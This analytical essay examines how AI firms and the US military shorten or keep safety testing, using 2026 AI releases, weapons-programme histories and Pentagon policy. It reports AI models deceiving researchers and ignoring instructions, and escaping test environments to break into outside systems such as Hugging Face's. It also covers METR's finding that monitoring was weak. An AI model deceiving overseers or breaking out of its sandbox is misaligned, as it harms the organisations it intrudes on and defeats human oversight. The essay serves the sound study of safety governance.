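Companies have also delayed or restricted releases to their own disadvantage. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general use because of its ability to hack. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software first. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

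In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found from public evidence that Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The restriction lasted about two months. If Epoch's estimate roughly measures Anthropic's lead in hacking, the company could wait without much fear of being overtaken. This fits the one-shot model with public information, in which a leader is as careful as its lead allows. It is weak evidence that Anthropic would wait as long if a rival were only a few weeks behind.

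*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some work and slowed its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model did reach that level. With suitable tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross this threshold, so the company's own rules required stronger safeguards.

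OpenAI launched Astra later that month, less than eight weeks after announcing the slowdown. Whether this was long enough depends on the safeguards. But the tests did affect the schedule, which would not happen at a company that tested only for show.

OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled its next model. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar, the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. By 17 November Epoch AI was reporting results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the cancellation delayed OpenAI's next release by several weeks at most.

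This is good evidence that OpenAI will stop a release when tests find a serious fault, even during a period of rapid launches. But businesses would hesitate to buy a model that lies and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop this release. A rare fault that customers would probably never notice would be a harder test of the company's restraint.

OpenAI's leaders have gone further in their public statements. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that laboratories may need to slow down as AI does more of the research and becomes harder to monitor. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,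 2026) sets his statement beside reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### When a test causes the harm

Safety testing can cause harm as well as take time. OpenAI measures how well a model can attack computers by reducing the model's safeguards and letting it try in an isolated environment. During such evaluations in 2026, its models got round the isolation and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

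Anthropic and Meta have had incidents similar to OpenAI's. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Meta disclosed that a model got out of its environment during a test.

These incidents contradict Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a system does no harm before the firm deploys it. A longer test gives a model with dangerous skills more time to escape, so extra testing may not reduce the total risk unless the test environment is secure. A company could therefore have good reason to postpone a test until it can isolate the model better, provided it also postpones the release.

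OpenAI's August 2026 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, describes three measures: securing the research environment, monitoring models' written reasoning more closely, and doing more work on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. These measures affect how quickly a company can build its next model, unlike a test shortly before release.

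### How much current testing can establish

Even a company that takes its time may not learn how safe its model is. The best available check is METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. METR relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or on the training meant to make the models trustworthy.

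METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic had also shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

A conclusion that rests on a model's limited capability becomes weaker with each more capable model, and companies now release one every few weeks. The finding also weakens the race models' assumption that each developer knows its own safety level, s. If METR is right, a developer that doubles its testing time may hardly know whether s has changed. A month of the same tests is then less useful than the race models imply, and a month spent developing better tests, or holding off on making the AI more capable, is more useful.

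If the tests OpenAI shortened could not have detected the worst dangers, shortening them did little to increase those dangers, though it may have let through ordinary faults they could have caught. For the worst dangers, the more important decision is whether to build a stronger system before anyone knows how to test it. METR reviewed only one company, which had agreed to show it unpublished material. Nothing in the review suggests that less open companies can establish more.

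### Attempts to slow down together

If companies lose out by waiting mainly because their rivals keep going, they should prefer to slow down together. Hassabis and Amodei said much the same at Davos in January 2026. In September, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei presented a plan to "pace the frontier" by developing the most capable AI more cautiously. OpenAI has since supported the idea. Its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the laboratories, combined with government measures that change their incentives and make it easier for them to monitor each other. But the paper's concrete proposals are about defending computers against attack, and it leaves proposals about pace for later.

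Fortune (2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already accepted, in early August, a voluntary framework for the US government to review new models. The administration decided not to publish it, so the public does not know which models it covers or how capable a model must be to come under review. The rivals that signed can know what rules they share, but smaller companies that were not at the meeting could not know whether the rules would apply to them.

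The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that the accord covers AI in general, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for the technology. The accord describes four layers of control but gives no dates for them. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

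| Layer of the accord | Its task | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and use, and keep models out of systems they should not enter | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company repairs faults | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Company hires one by 31 December 2026 |
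| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three and receive their reports | Company aims to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The commitments set no deadline for an auditor to finish. Under the official wording, the companies only "will aim" to have the board committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord carries no legal penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, while Amodei described it as "a start".

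The layers address some weaknesses. An auditor who checks whether controls work could find monitoring gaps like the one METR noticed, and executives have a harder time keeping a board uninformed when it hears directly from safety staff. But the accord sets no minimum testing time and no limit on the pace of development. In Gan's model, audits without a limit on pace lower the risk but lead laboratories to race faster.

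The accord also does little to provide the quick news of each other's restraint that Fudenberg and Koh's firms rely on. Auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so rivals learn nothing from them directly. The companies agreed to meet regularly about standards and could use those meetings to share such information. Even then, a Chinese laboratory, or a large American one such as Microsoft or Amazon, could continue at full speed without breaking any promise, because the accord covers only six American companies.

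### Telling competition from other causes

A company may shorten its tests because a rival is close, because customers want the product, because its tools have improved, or because it has always preferred to fix faults after release. The accounts above contain some evidence for each reason. One of Criddle's sources said that OpenAI wanted its model out faster because demand had grown, which would be a reason to hurry even without competitors. Robinson blamed culture, Coxon blamed fear of rivals, and OpenAI credited automation. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each would show up differently in a company's records.

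| Main cause of shorter tests | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| A close rival | Tests end sooner after a rival's unexpected launch, especially for products that compete with it directly |
| Customer demand | Tests shorten as a week of sales becomes more valuable, with or without a rival |
| Better tools | Tests take less time but find as many of the faults already known to exist |
| A habit of repairing later | Tests are short for all products, including those with no competitor |

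OpenAI's claim about better tools is the easiest to check. A new team could spend one week testing an old model, such as GPT-4, with today's tools, without being told which dangerous capabilities earlier testers took two months to find. If the team found them, OpenAI's explanation would be much stronger. If it did not, the company would have saved time by giving up some of its ability to find faults.

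Researchers could measure how a rival's launch affects testing by comparing tests already under way when a competitor launched by surprise with similar tests that faced no such launch. Expected launches are less useful because the company may have hurried its tests from the start. Researchers would also have to account for what the tests found, since testing can justifiably end early when a model has few faults. Drugs approved just before a deadline are hard to compare with other drugs for the same reason.

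Researchers would need the date each test began and ended, the staff and computing power it used, the faults it found, and the reason given for stopping. Companies have these records or could easily keep them. The auditors they have promised to hire by 31 December could collect this information from all six in a common form, but the commitments announced so far do not include this.

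## Weapons programmes that went ahead of their tests

American weapons programmes leave a better public record of their testing than AI companies do, because Congress has its own auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and the Pentagon has an office that reports on operational tests. Their reports often show who cut a test and what those people hoped to save. People mostly study these programmes because something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often a shortcut ends badly. They are more useful for finding out why a programme took a shortcut, which matters because a race model explains a shortcut only if a rival's progress was the reason.

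### Shortcuts that saved money

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its two rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. Its development flight tests began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) describes how managers recovered time and money by deleting tests, postponing them or replacing them with simulations. They cut one set of handling tests from 103 flight conditions to 49, and pilots flew only 33 of those, leaving out 16 at low speeds with a heavy load.

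The set included tests for vortex ring state, in which a rotor that descends quickly at low forward speed loses lift. A conventional helicopter in this state would probably hit the ground upright. On the V-22, one rotor can lose lift before the other, which makes the aircraft roll and dive. This happened during operational testing in Arizona in April 2000 and killed 19 Marines.

Investigators blamed pilot error and a descent far faster than the flight manual allowed, Paul Lewis reported for FlightGlobal. But the Navy's test report, which GAO quotes, found that the manual's warning was too weak because fast descents had not been fully tested. The flight simulator also did not reproduce the loss of control. The incomplete testing therefore probably made the accident more likely, although nobody can show that completing it would have prevented the accident. The Pentagon's test office noted that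 other military helicopter programmes had not examined this danger either.

No foreign rival was about to field an aircraft like the V-22. GAO found that many weapons programmes face a different pressure, because a failed test makes a programme look less attractive and can cost it funding. Managers therefore have a reason to postpone the hardest tests and say little about the results. They compete with other American programmes for money, and finding a fault can lose them that money even if no competitor moves faster. The V-22's manufacturers had less reason to worry about faults found late, because their contract left the government to pay for design changes.

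The V-22 returned to flight in May 2002 under a stricter plan. According to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), each block of tests began only after the earlier tests it depended on, and fast descents were tested first. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* counts 35 deaths after the aircraft was declared ready for initial operations in 2007, compared with 30 before. Component failures were the main cause of at least two of the four fatal accidents since 2022.

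The F-35 fighter is a much larger example of concurrency, or starting production before testing is complete. The table gives the Pentagon's F-35 purchases up to 2008 and its plans from then on, as GAO reported them in 2009.

| Year | Aircraft bought so far | Money committed so far | Flight tests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 14 | $3.6 billion | Under 1% |
| 2010 | 62 | $15.4 billion | 9% |
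| 2012 | 241 | $42.5 billion | 62% |
| 2013 | 360 | $57.0 billion | 88% |
| 2014 | 506 | $72.3 billion | 100% |

GAO wanted the Pentagon to buy no more than 24 Joint Strike Fighters a year until 2010. The Pentagon refused, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not the Right JSF Answer*. The Pentagon thought a major flaw was unlikely, and argued that slower production would certainly make each aircraft more expensive. It also cited the armed services' operational needs.

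This argument can be sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slower production adds $5 million to the price of each aircraft and that a serious flaw would cost $25 million per aircraft to repair. Buying early is then cheaper if the chance of such a flaw is below 20 percent. But people who want a programme to continue may underestimate that chance, and the repair bill grows if testing falls behind while production continues.

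Fifteen years after the first purchases, the F-35 had not finished operational testing, yet the Pentagon was buying up to 152 a year. Defense News' *One-third of F-35s could be delivered before operational testing is complete* reports GAO's estimate that the services and other customers might have 1,115 aircraft by the end of 2023. GAO also warned that hundreds of jets would need costly new systems that would not be ready until at least 2029 (Defense One, 2022). In 2024 the manufacturer was putting new F-35s into storage while engineers tested an upgrade, a delay that Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes to concurrency, the overlap of development and production.

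It is hard to tell whether the Pentagon's gamble saved money overall, because that depends on the total cost of these repairs and on how much early production saved. The Pentagon's estimate of more than $2 trillion for the F-35, which GAO cites, does not answer this because it covers upgrades and the cost of running 2,470 aircraft over a 77-year programme. The "operational needs" may have included a foreign rival, but the reason the Pentagon spelled out was the price per aircraft.

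### A deadline for missile defence

Ground-based missile defence was more clearly a response to a foreign threat. On 17 December 2002 President Bush announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to field interceptors by 2004. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* says the system was initially meant to defend against long-range missiles that North Korea might later deploy, and argues that the Pentagon should have stopped fielding it until it had been tested under realistic conditions.

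A few months before the deadline, GAO found that the Pentagon had not flight-tested any component in the form it was about to field. The agency in charge met the date, but a year later it had 10 interceptors in place instead of the planned 20. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* of 2006 reported that the agency had also exceeded its $6.7 billion cost goal by about $1 billion, mostly because of the added cost of sustaining what it had fielded.

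Completing the missing tests took much longer than fielding the interceptors. In March 2019 the agency fired more than one interceptor at a target for the first time, 13 years behind schedule. GAO found that the programme's tests until then had achieved less than half the operational realism they should have (Inside Defense).

The best evidence that the deadline caused the shortcuts is how the same agency handled two weapons it was not about to field, an airborne laser and a different interceptor. GAO found that the agency proved the technology for those two before going further. With the ground-based system, the agency developed, produced and fielded equipment at the same time, before testing the system from end to end. The comparison is imperfect because the other two weapons were at an earlier stage, when the agency had less to gain by hurrying.

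A model of two sides racing to field the same technology fits this case poorly, because North Korea was building missiles, not a missile shield. The President also chose a calendar date, so the pressure did not change with each North Korean advance. The argument for hurrying was that even an unreliable defence might stop a missile. This is reasonable if leaders remember how unreliable the defence is, but dangerous if they take risks in a crisis because they expect it to work.

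### Trucks that were worth hurrying

Sometimes delay is more dangerous than fielding equipment before testing is finished. Roadside bombs caused about three quarters of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan up to July 2008. In response, the Pentagon bought mine-resistant trucks with angled undersides that deflect a blast. Michael Sullivan of the GAO told Congress in *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) that the Pentagon ordered thousands of these trucks before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended. By May 2008, a little over a year after the main contracts, manufacturers had delivered 9,121.

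The Pentagon ordered at least four trucks from each of nine manufacturers and tested their blast protection first, leaving longer endurance tests until later. One manufacturer could not deliver in time and another's trucks failed the minimum requirements, so both lost their contracts. The Department of Defense's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* reports that all six types eventually passed the tests of crew protection, but two were unsuitable for regular operations, mainly because they broke down too often. The Pentagon had postponed tests for the faults it could most easily tolerate, and the main faults it discovered late were of that kind.

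Testing also caused little of the delay. Marine commanders asked for better-protected vehicles in February 2005, and the Marine Corps at first sent them more heavily armoured Humvees. It took 21 months to place the first contract for the new trucks and about 33 to have an initial force in use. An internal Marine Corps study concluded that the delay had led to hundreds of deaths and injuries (6abc's *Study* (2008)). The study attributed the delay to mismanagement, objections to the price, and fear that the trucks would threaten other vehicle programmes.

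Whether the trucks saved many lives is disputed. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said in 2011 that they had saved thousands, and in 2012 Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter said troops were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion in one than in a Humvee. Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012) contrasts these claims with the work of the economists Rohlfs and Sullivan. Their 2011 paper, *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, covered about a fifth of the Army's battalions in one theatre over 71 months. They found that replacing light vehicles with medium-armoured ones reduced deaths in infantry units, but that replacing the medium vehicles with the heaviest ones, at more than three times the price, made no appreciable difference.

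Both claims could be true. When few bombs are going off, a truck can protect its crew far better in an explosion without changing a battalion's monthly deaths much. The heavy trucks arrived as the fighting was subsiding. Rohlfs and Sullivan found suggestive evidence that the trucks would have been worth the money in a more violent period, which supports the complaint that they came too late. The economists' method also doesn't count any attacks that the trucks discouraged. On this evidence, the trucks probably saved lives, but the number is very uncertain.

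The war made this programme urgent, and testers later used more powerful bombs because the enemy was adapting. Speed mattered even though the Pentagon did not need to be first, because each month without better protection exposed more soldiers to bombs, much as each month's delay in releasing an effective drug leaves more patients untreated.

Concurrency cost less here than with the F-35 because the Pentagon used only proven technology. A lighter truck for Afghanistan followed the same approach, and GAO found no major problems even though the Pentagon fielded it while still testing it. GAO's *Mixed Progress in Achieving Acquisition Goals and Improving Accountability* concludes that committing to production before development is complete often leads to poor performance, higher costs and delays. But GAO does not say how often, and its examples are two missile-defence programmes that ran into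 trouble. Comparing many programmes with similar technology but different amounts of concurrency would give stronger evidence. The trucks and the fighter suggest that concurrency is most expensive when tests are likely to change the design.

### Patriot and the test results nobody used

The Army's Patriot air-defence system had been in service for 19 years when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, so nobody had rushed it into the field. American crews used it in 11 engagements, nine of them against Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, judged this missile defence a substantial success. In the other two engagements, Patriot shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

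Operational tests had already revealed part of the problem. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), by an Army psychologist who investigated the losses, reports that the software mistook one kind of flying object for another in several tests. Developers did not fully correct this, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the software's errors, but no test checked whether they could.

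The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which ran largely automatically. This suited a heavy missile attack, when people have only seconds to react. But in Iraq the enemy fired nine missiles, while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The electronic signals that should have identified those aircraft worked very poorly, as they had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had made sure the problem was fixed.

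Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. By Kaur's arithmetic, testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights without an error to rule out a fault that rare, which is more than were flown in the whole war. So more flight tests alone could not have shown the system was safe enough. The Army could have acted on the errors it had already seen, and tested crews with confusing situations in which the software was wrong.

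After the Tornado incident, some units improvised a safeguard by keeping their launchers on standby so that crews could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, the officer meant only to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired. The Patriot missile found no enemy missile and hit the F/A-18 instead, causing the second loss.

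Hawley traces the misplaced trust to Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, after which the Army reduced training and used less experienced crews. In 1992 he warned against relying on the automatic mode, which gives him a stake in this explanation, though the Board independently reached a similar view of the operators' trust. The Army has since added a setting that requires an operator to approve each engagement (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011), but Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests. Complacency was enough to cause these problems, with no need for a rival, a war or a budget deadline.

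### How the submarine fleet kept its inspections

The US Navy learned to protect safety checks from the schedule after losing a submarine. USS Thresher, the first of a new and faster class, sank on a deep test dive in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The submarine had about 3,000 such joints, and during its last refit the shipyard had inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic test, but only where this would not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were.

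Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to ensure that a submarine stays watertight and can return to the surface. Before a new or refitted submarine goes to sea, inspectors need a signed record of the work on every part that affects either ability, and even good work does not count without one. Only a separate technical authority can waive a requirement, not the manager responsible for cost and schedule. A third office audits compliance.

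The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the following 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The drop is too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE was not the only cause, since submarines and their equipment also improved greatly. In 1985 the Navy set up an independent safety office, whose audits found discrepancies in the programme. A wider review then found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat the programme's standards as goals rather than requirements.

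SUBSAFE operated for 28 years of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was a serious rival under the sea, so military rivalry does not make safety shortcuts inevitable. The Navy had strong reasons to be careful, because a flooded submarine kills its own crew and removes an expensive ship from the fleet. It also kept the programme narrow. SUBSAFE leaves weapons, fire and the reactor to other safety programmes, and it does not cover whether a submarine can complete its mission. This narrow scope makes the rules easier to defend against people who want to move faster, but it depends on engineers knowing which parts must not fail and how to inspect them.

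## Military policy on testing AI in 2025 and 2026

The United States publishes more about how it tests military AI than China or Russia does, so its policy changes are the easiest to follow. American leaders have kept a written rule that autonomous weapons must pass realistic tests, but since early 2025 they have cut the office that judges such tests, told the armed forces to put speed first, and ordered an update of the rule.

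### The rule on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense sets its testing rules for autonomous weapons in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Developers must check a weapon's hardware and software, then test the whole weapon under realistic conditions, including against an opponent who adapts to it. The tests must show that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, and that it stops the engagement or requests its operator's input if it cannot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in a primer on the directive that a weapon must be tested again when its behaviour may have changed, for instance because it has learned from new data.

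Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt from this review but still need testing. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

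The directive covers weapons but not most of the software that helps people choose targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. Otherwise, the directive's tests may not apply to a model that recommends targets, even if its users almost always accept the recommendation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* makes a more modest request for clearer terms, since people often confuse "semi-autonomous" weapons with "operator-supervised" ones, and these labels determine which weapons get the senior review.

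The department told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible. But the directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). And an operator is a reliable safeguard only if testers have checked that operators can catch the software's errors, which the Army had not done with Patriot.

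On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The requirements described above date from 2023.

### Cuts to the test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the service buying a weapon would judge whether it worked. The services still run most of the tests, but for larger programmes the office approves test plans, examines the results and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. Its reports on the V-22 and other troubled programmes are a large part of the public record.

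In late May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant, non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons deliveries to troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small staff might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

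The order did not cancel any test, and a smaller office might do the essential work if half of its former tasks were redundant. But Hegseth's standard, whether the law requires a task, is a poor guide to whether the task finds faults, because much of the knowledge of how to test learning systems is recent and laws written for ships and aircraft do not cover it.

The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. Meanwhile, a Senate committee wants to give the office what would be its hardest task yet, checking that autonomous weapons work against enemies that adapt.

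### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth set out the new priorities on 9 January 2026 in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration now also calls the Defense Department. He describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He writes that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment or estimate either risk, so readers cannot tell how badly aligned a model would have to be for the risks of using it to outweigh the risks of delay.

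Several of his orders affect testing directly:

- The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's AI work, must arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. This is to be a primary criterion in future purchases of models.
- Test and evaluation appears in a list of areas where officials must remove "blockers", together with certification, contracting, hiring and data sharing. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war".
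- A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
- Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use" of the product.

The 30-day target requires suppliers and the department to be able to deploy a model within that time, but it does not oblige anyone to field a model that fails a test. Thirty days is plenty of time for automated testing but leaves little time for trials with ordinary users, which require units to provide people and equipment.

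A developer can concentrate its tests on the uses it permits, but contract terms permitting "any lawful use" allow the armed forces to use the model for tasks the developer never tested. The military then has to test the model on those tasks itself.

The department's measures will also influence how much testing managers do. Hegseth orders the department to measure how quickly teams deploy AI and complete each cycle of improvement, how much people use the systems, and how much the systems help the mission. Usage and benefit to the mission will largely decide which projects get funding in future. These figures should reflect a failure that spoils a mission, but they would not reflect a hidden fault that has not yet caused trouble. Managers who find such a fault have the same reason to keep quiet as the managers of earlier weapons programmes, because reporting it could lose them funding.

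The board gives the power to waive safety requirements to people whose task is to speed things up. In the submarine fleet, that power belongs to engineers who are not responsible for the schedule. By law, a major weapons programme may not enter full production until operational testing is complete, and the board cannot waive this, but many AI tools and cheap drones are too small to count as major programmes. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the board could in principle waive its tests, though Hegseth does not name the directive. The memorandum does not require the board to publish its decisions.

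The military services use the same language. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink tells every leader "to dismantle barriers" and to focus on getting AI to operators.

### Faster adoption and more assurance

Trump's order of 5 June repeats the demand for speed but covers testing in more detail. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The order defines each of these terms; a robust system, for example, maintains its performance in a variety of circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions.

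Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to draw up standard test methods for national security AI. He also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Common methods could shorten testing without weakening it, because one agency could rely on another's results instead of repeating the tests.

Another clause requires agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump presents this as a way to stop suppliers from switching off or degrading a tool, but it also prevents them from quietly replacing a tested model with an untested one.

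The order replaced National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security, and its associated guidance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. That objection concerns surveillance rather than weapons testing, on which the order is more demanding than Hegseth's memorandum. The order and the memorandum can conflict. If a standard test takes six weeks, officials will have to choose between the test method and the 30-day target.

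### The department's case for speed

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Hegseth adds that troops should not have to work with models that are months or years old while newer ones become "smarter and more robust every day". A long test does harm if replacing an old model with a better one would have been safer.

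War supports this argument more strongly than office software does. The defence analyst Daniel Patt told Congress in 2024 that satellite-guided American Excalibur artillery shells at first hit their targets in Ukraine about 70 percent of the time. Six weeks later the figure was 6 percent, because Russian forces had learned to jam the guidance. The shells had passed years of American tests. When an enemy adapts this fast, old test results are a poor guide to present performance, and being able to make and field a correction within weeks is more useful than another month of testing beforehand.

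Hegseth still wants AI tested, through "continuous field experimentation", in which operators use a system early and developers hear about its problems within days. This resembles operational testing, but it happens while the design is still easy to change. One of his seven leading projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Ender's Foundry, is meant to improve simulation. He also orders the AI office to set criteria for robust experiments.

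Some members of Congress are also impatient. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises delays in buying innovative technology and applying lessons from current wars.

Field experiments are good at finding common, obvious faults but much worse at finding rare ones. By Kaur's calculation, 200 drone flights without an accident rule out only an accident rate above about one in 67. Troops on exercise also seldom face an opponent who is seriously trying to deceive their software, and a real enemy may save its best methods for a war. An experiment can therefore replace only part of a formal test programme, and only if someone independent records the failures and decides whether they matter. The test office had that role for the largest programmes.

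### The critics' case

In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to any rapid rewrite of Directive 3000.09 that speeds up fielding or compresses testing. He feared friendly fire, harm to civilians, and the loss of access to bases and airspace in allied countries, on which American forces depend. An allied government might restrict that access if an autonomous weapon killed people in its country, so an enemy could gain by deliberately causing such an accident with a hastily fielded system.

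Weak testing creates a vulnerability that an enemy can exploit, so even a commander who cares only about winning would have to take it into account. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the danger and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory. He also asked about AI that recommends targets, which the directive's weapon tests largely don't cover. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), officials were by then hurrying to meet the 90-day deadline.

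Trials have shown the kind of fault that testers look for. In August 2025, Reuters reported that one drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California and another had run into it. In an earlier accident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats using software from the defence company Anduril had stopped moving during another Navy exercise. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of development.

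Anduril's argument is reasonable, since tests are meant to find faults before a war. All these incidents took place before Hegseth's January memorandum, so they are not evidence that it made testing worse. But basic faults were still appearing in autonomous boats when the Pentagon decided to field such systems faster.

The pressure for speed has continued. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum meant to shorten the approvals needed to buy and field counter-drone weapons. In September, Hegseth also announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone work under one headquarters, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. None of the milestones in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) concerns testing. The organisers write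 that if Congress does not pass the legislation the Pentagon wants, the defense secretary can delegate the authority he already has.

### What Congress might require

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a stricter framework on 10 June 2026 in its draft of the yearly defence policy bill. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for testing. Autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or stop an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not to choose nuclear targets.

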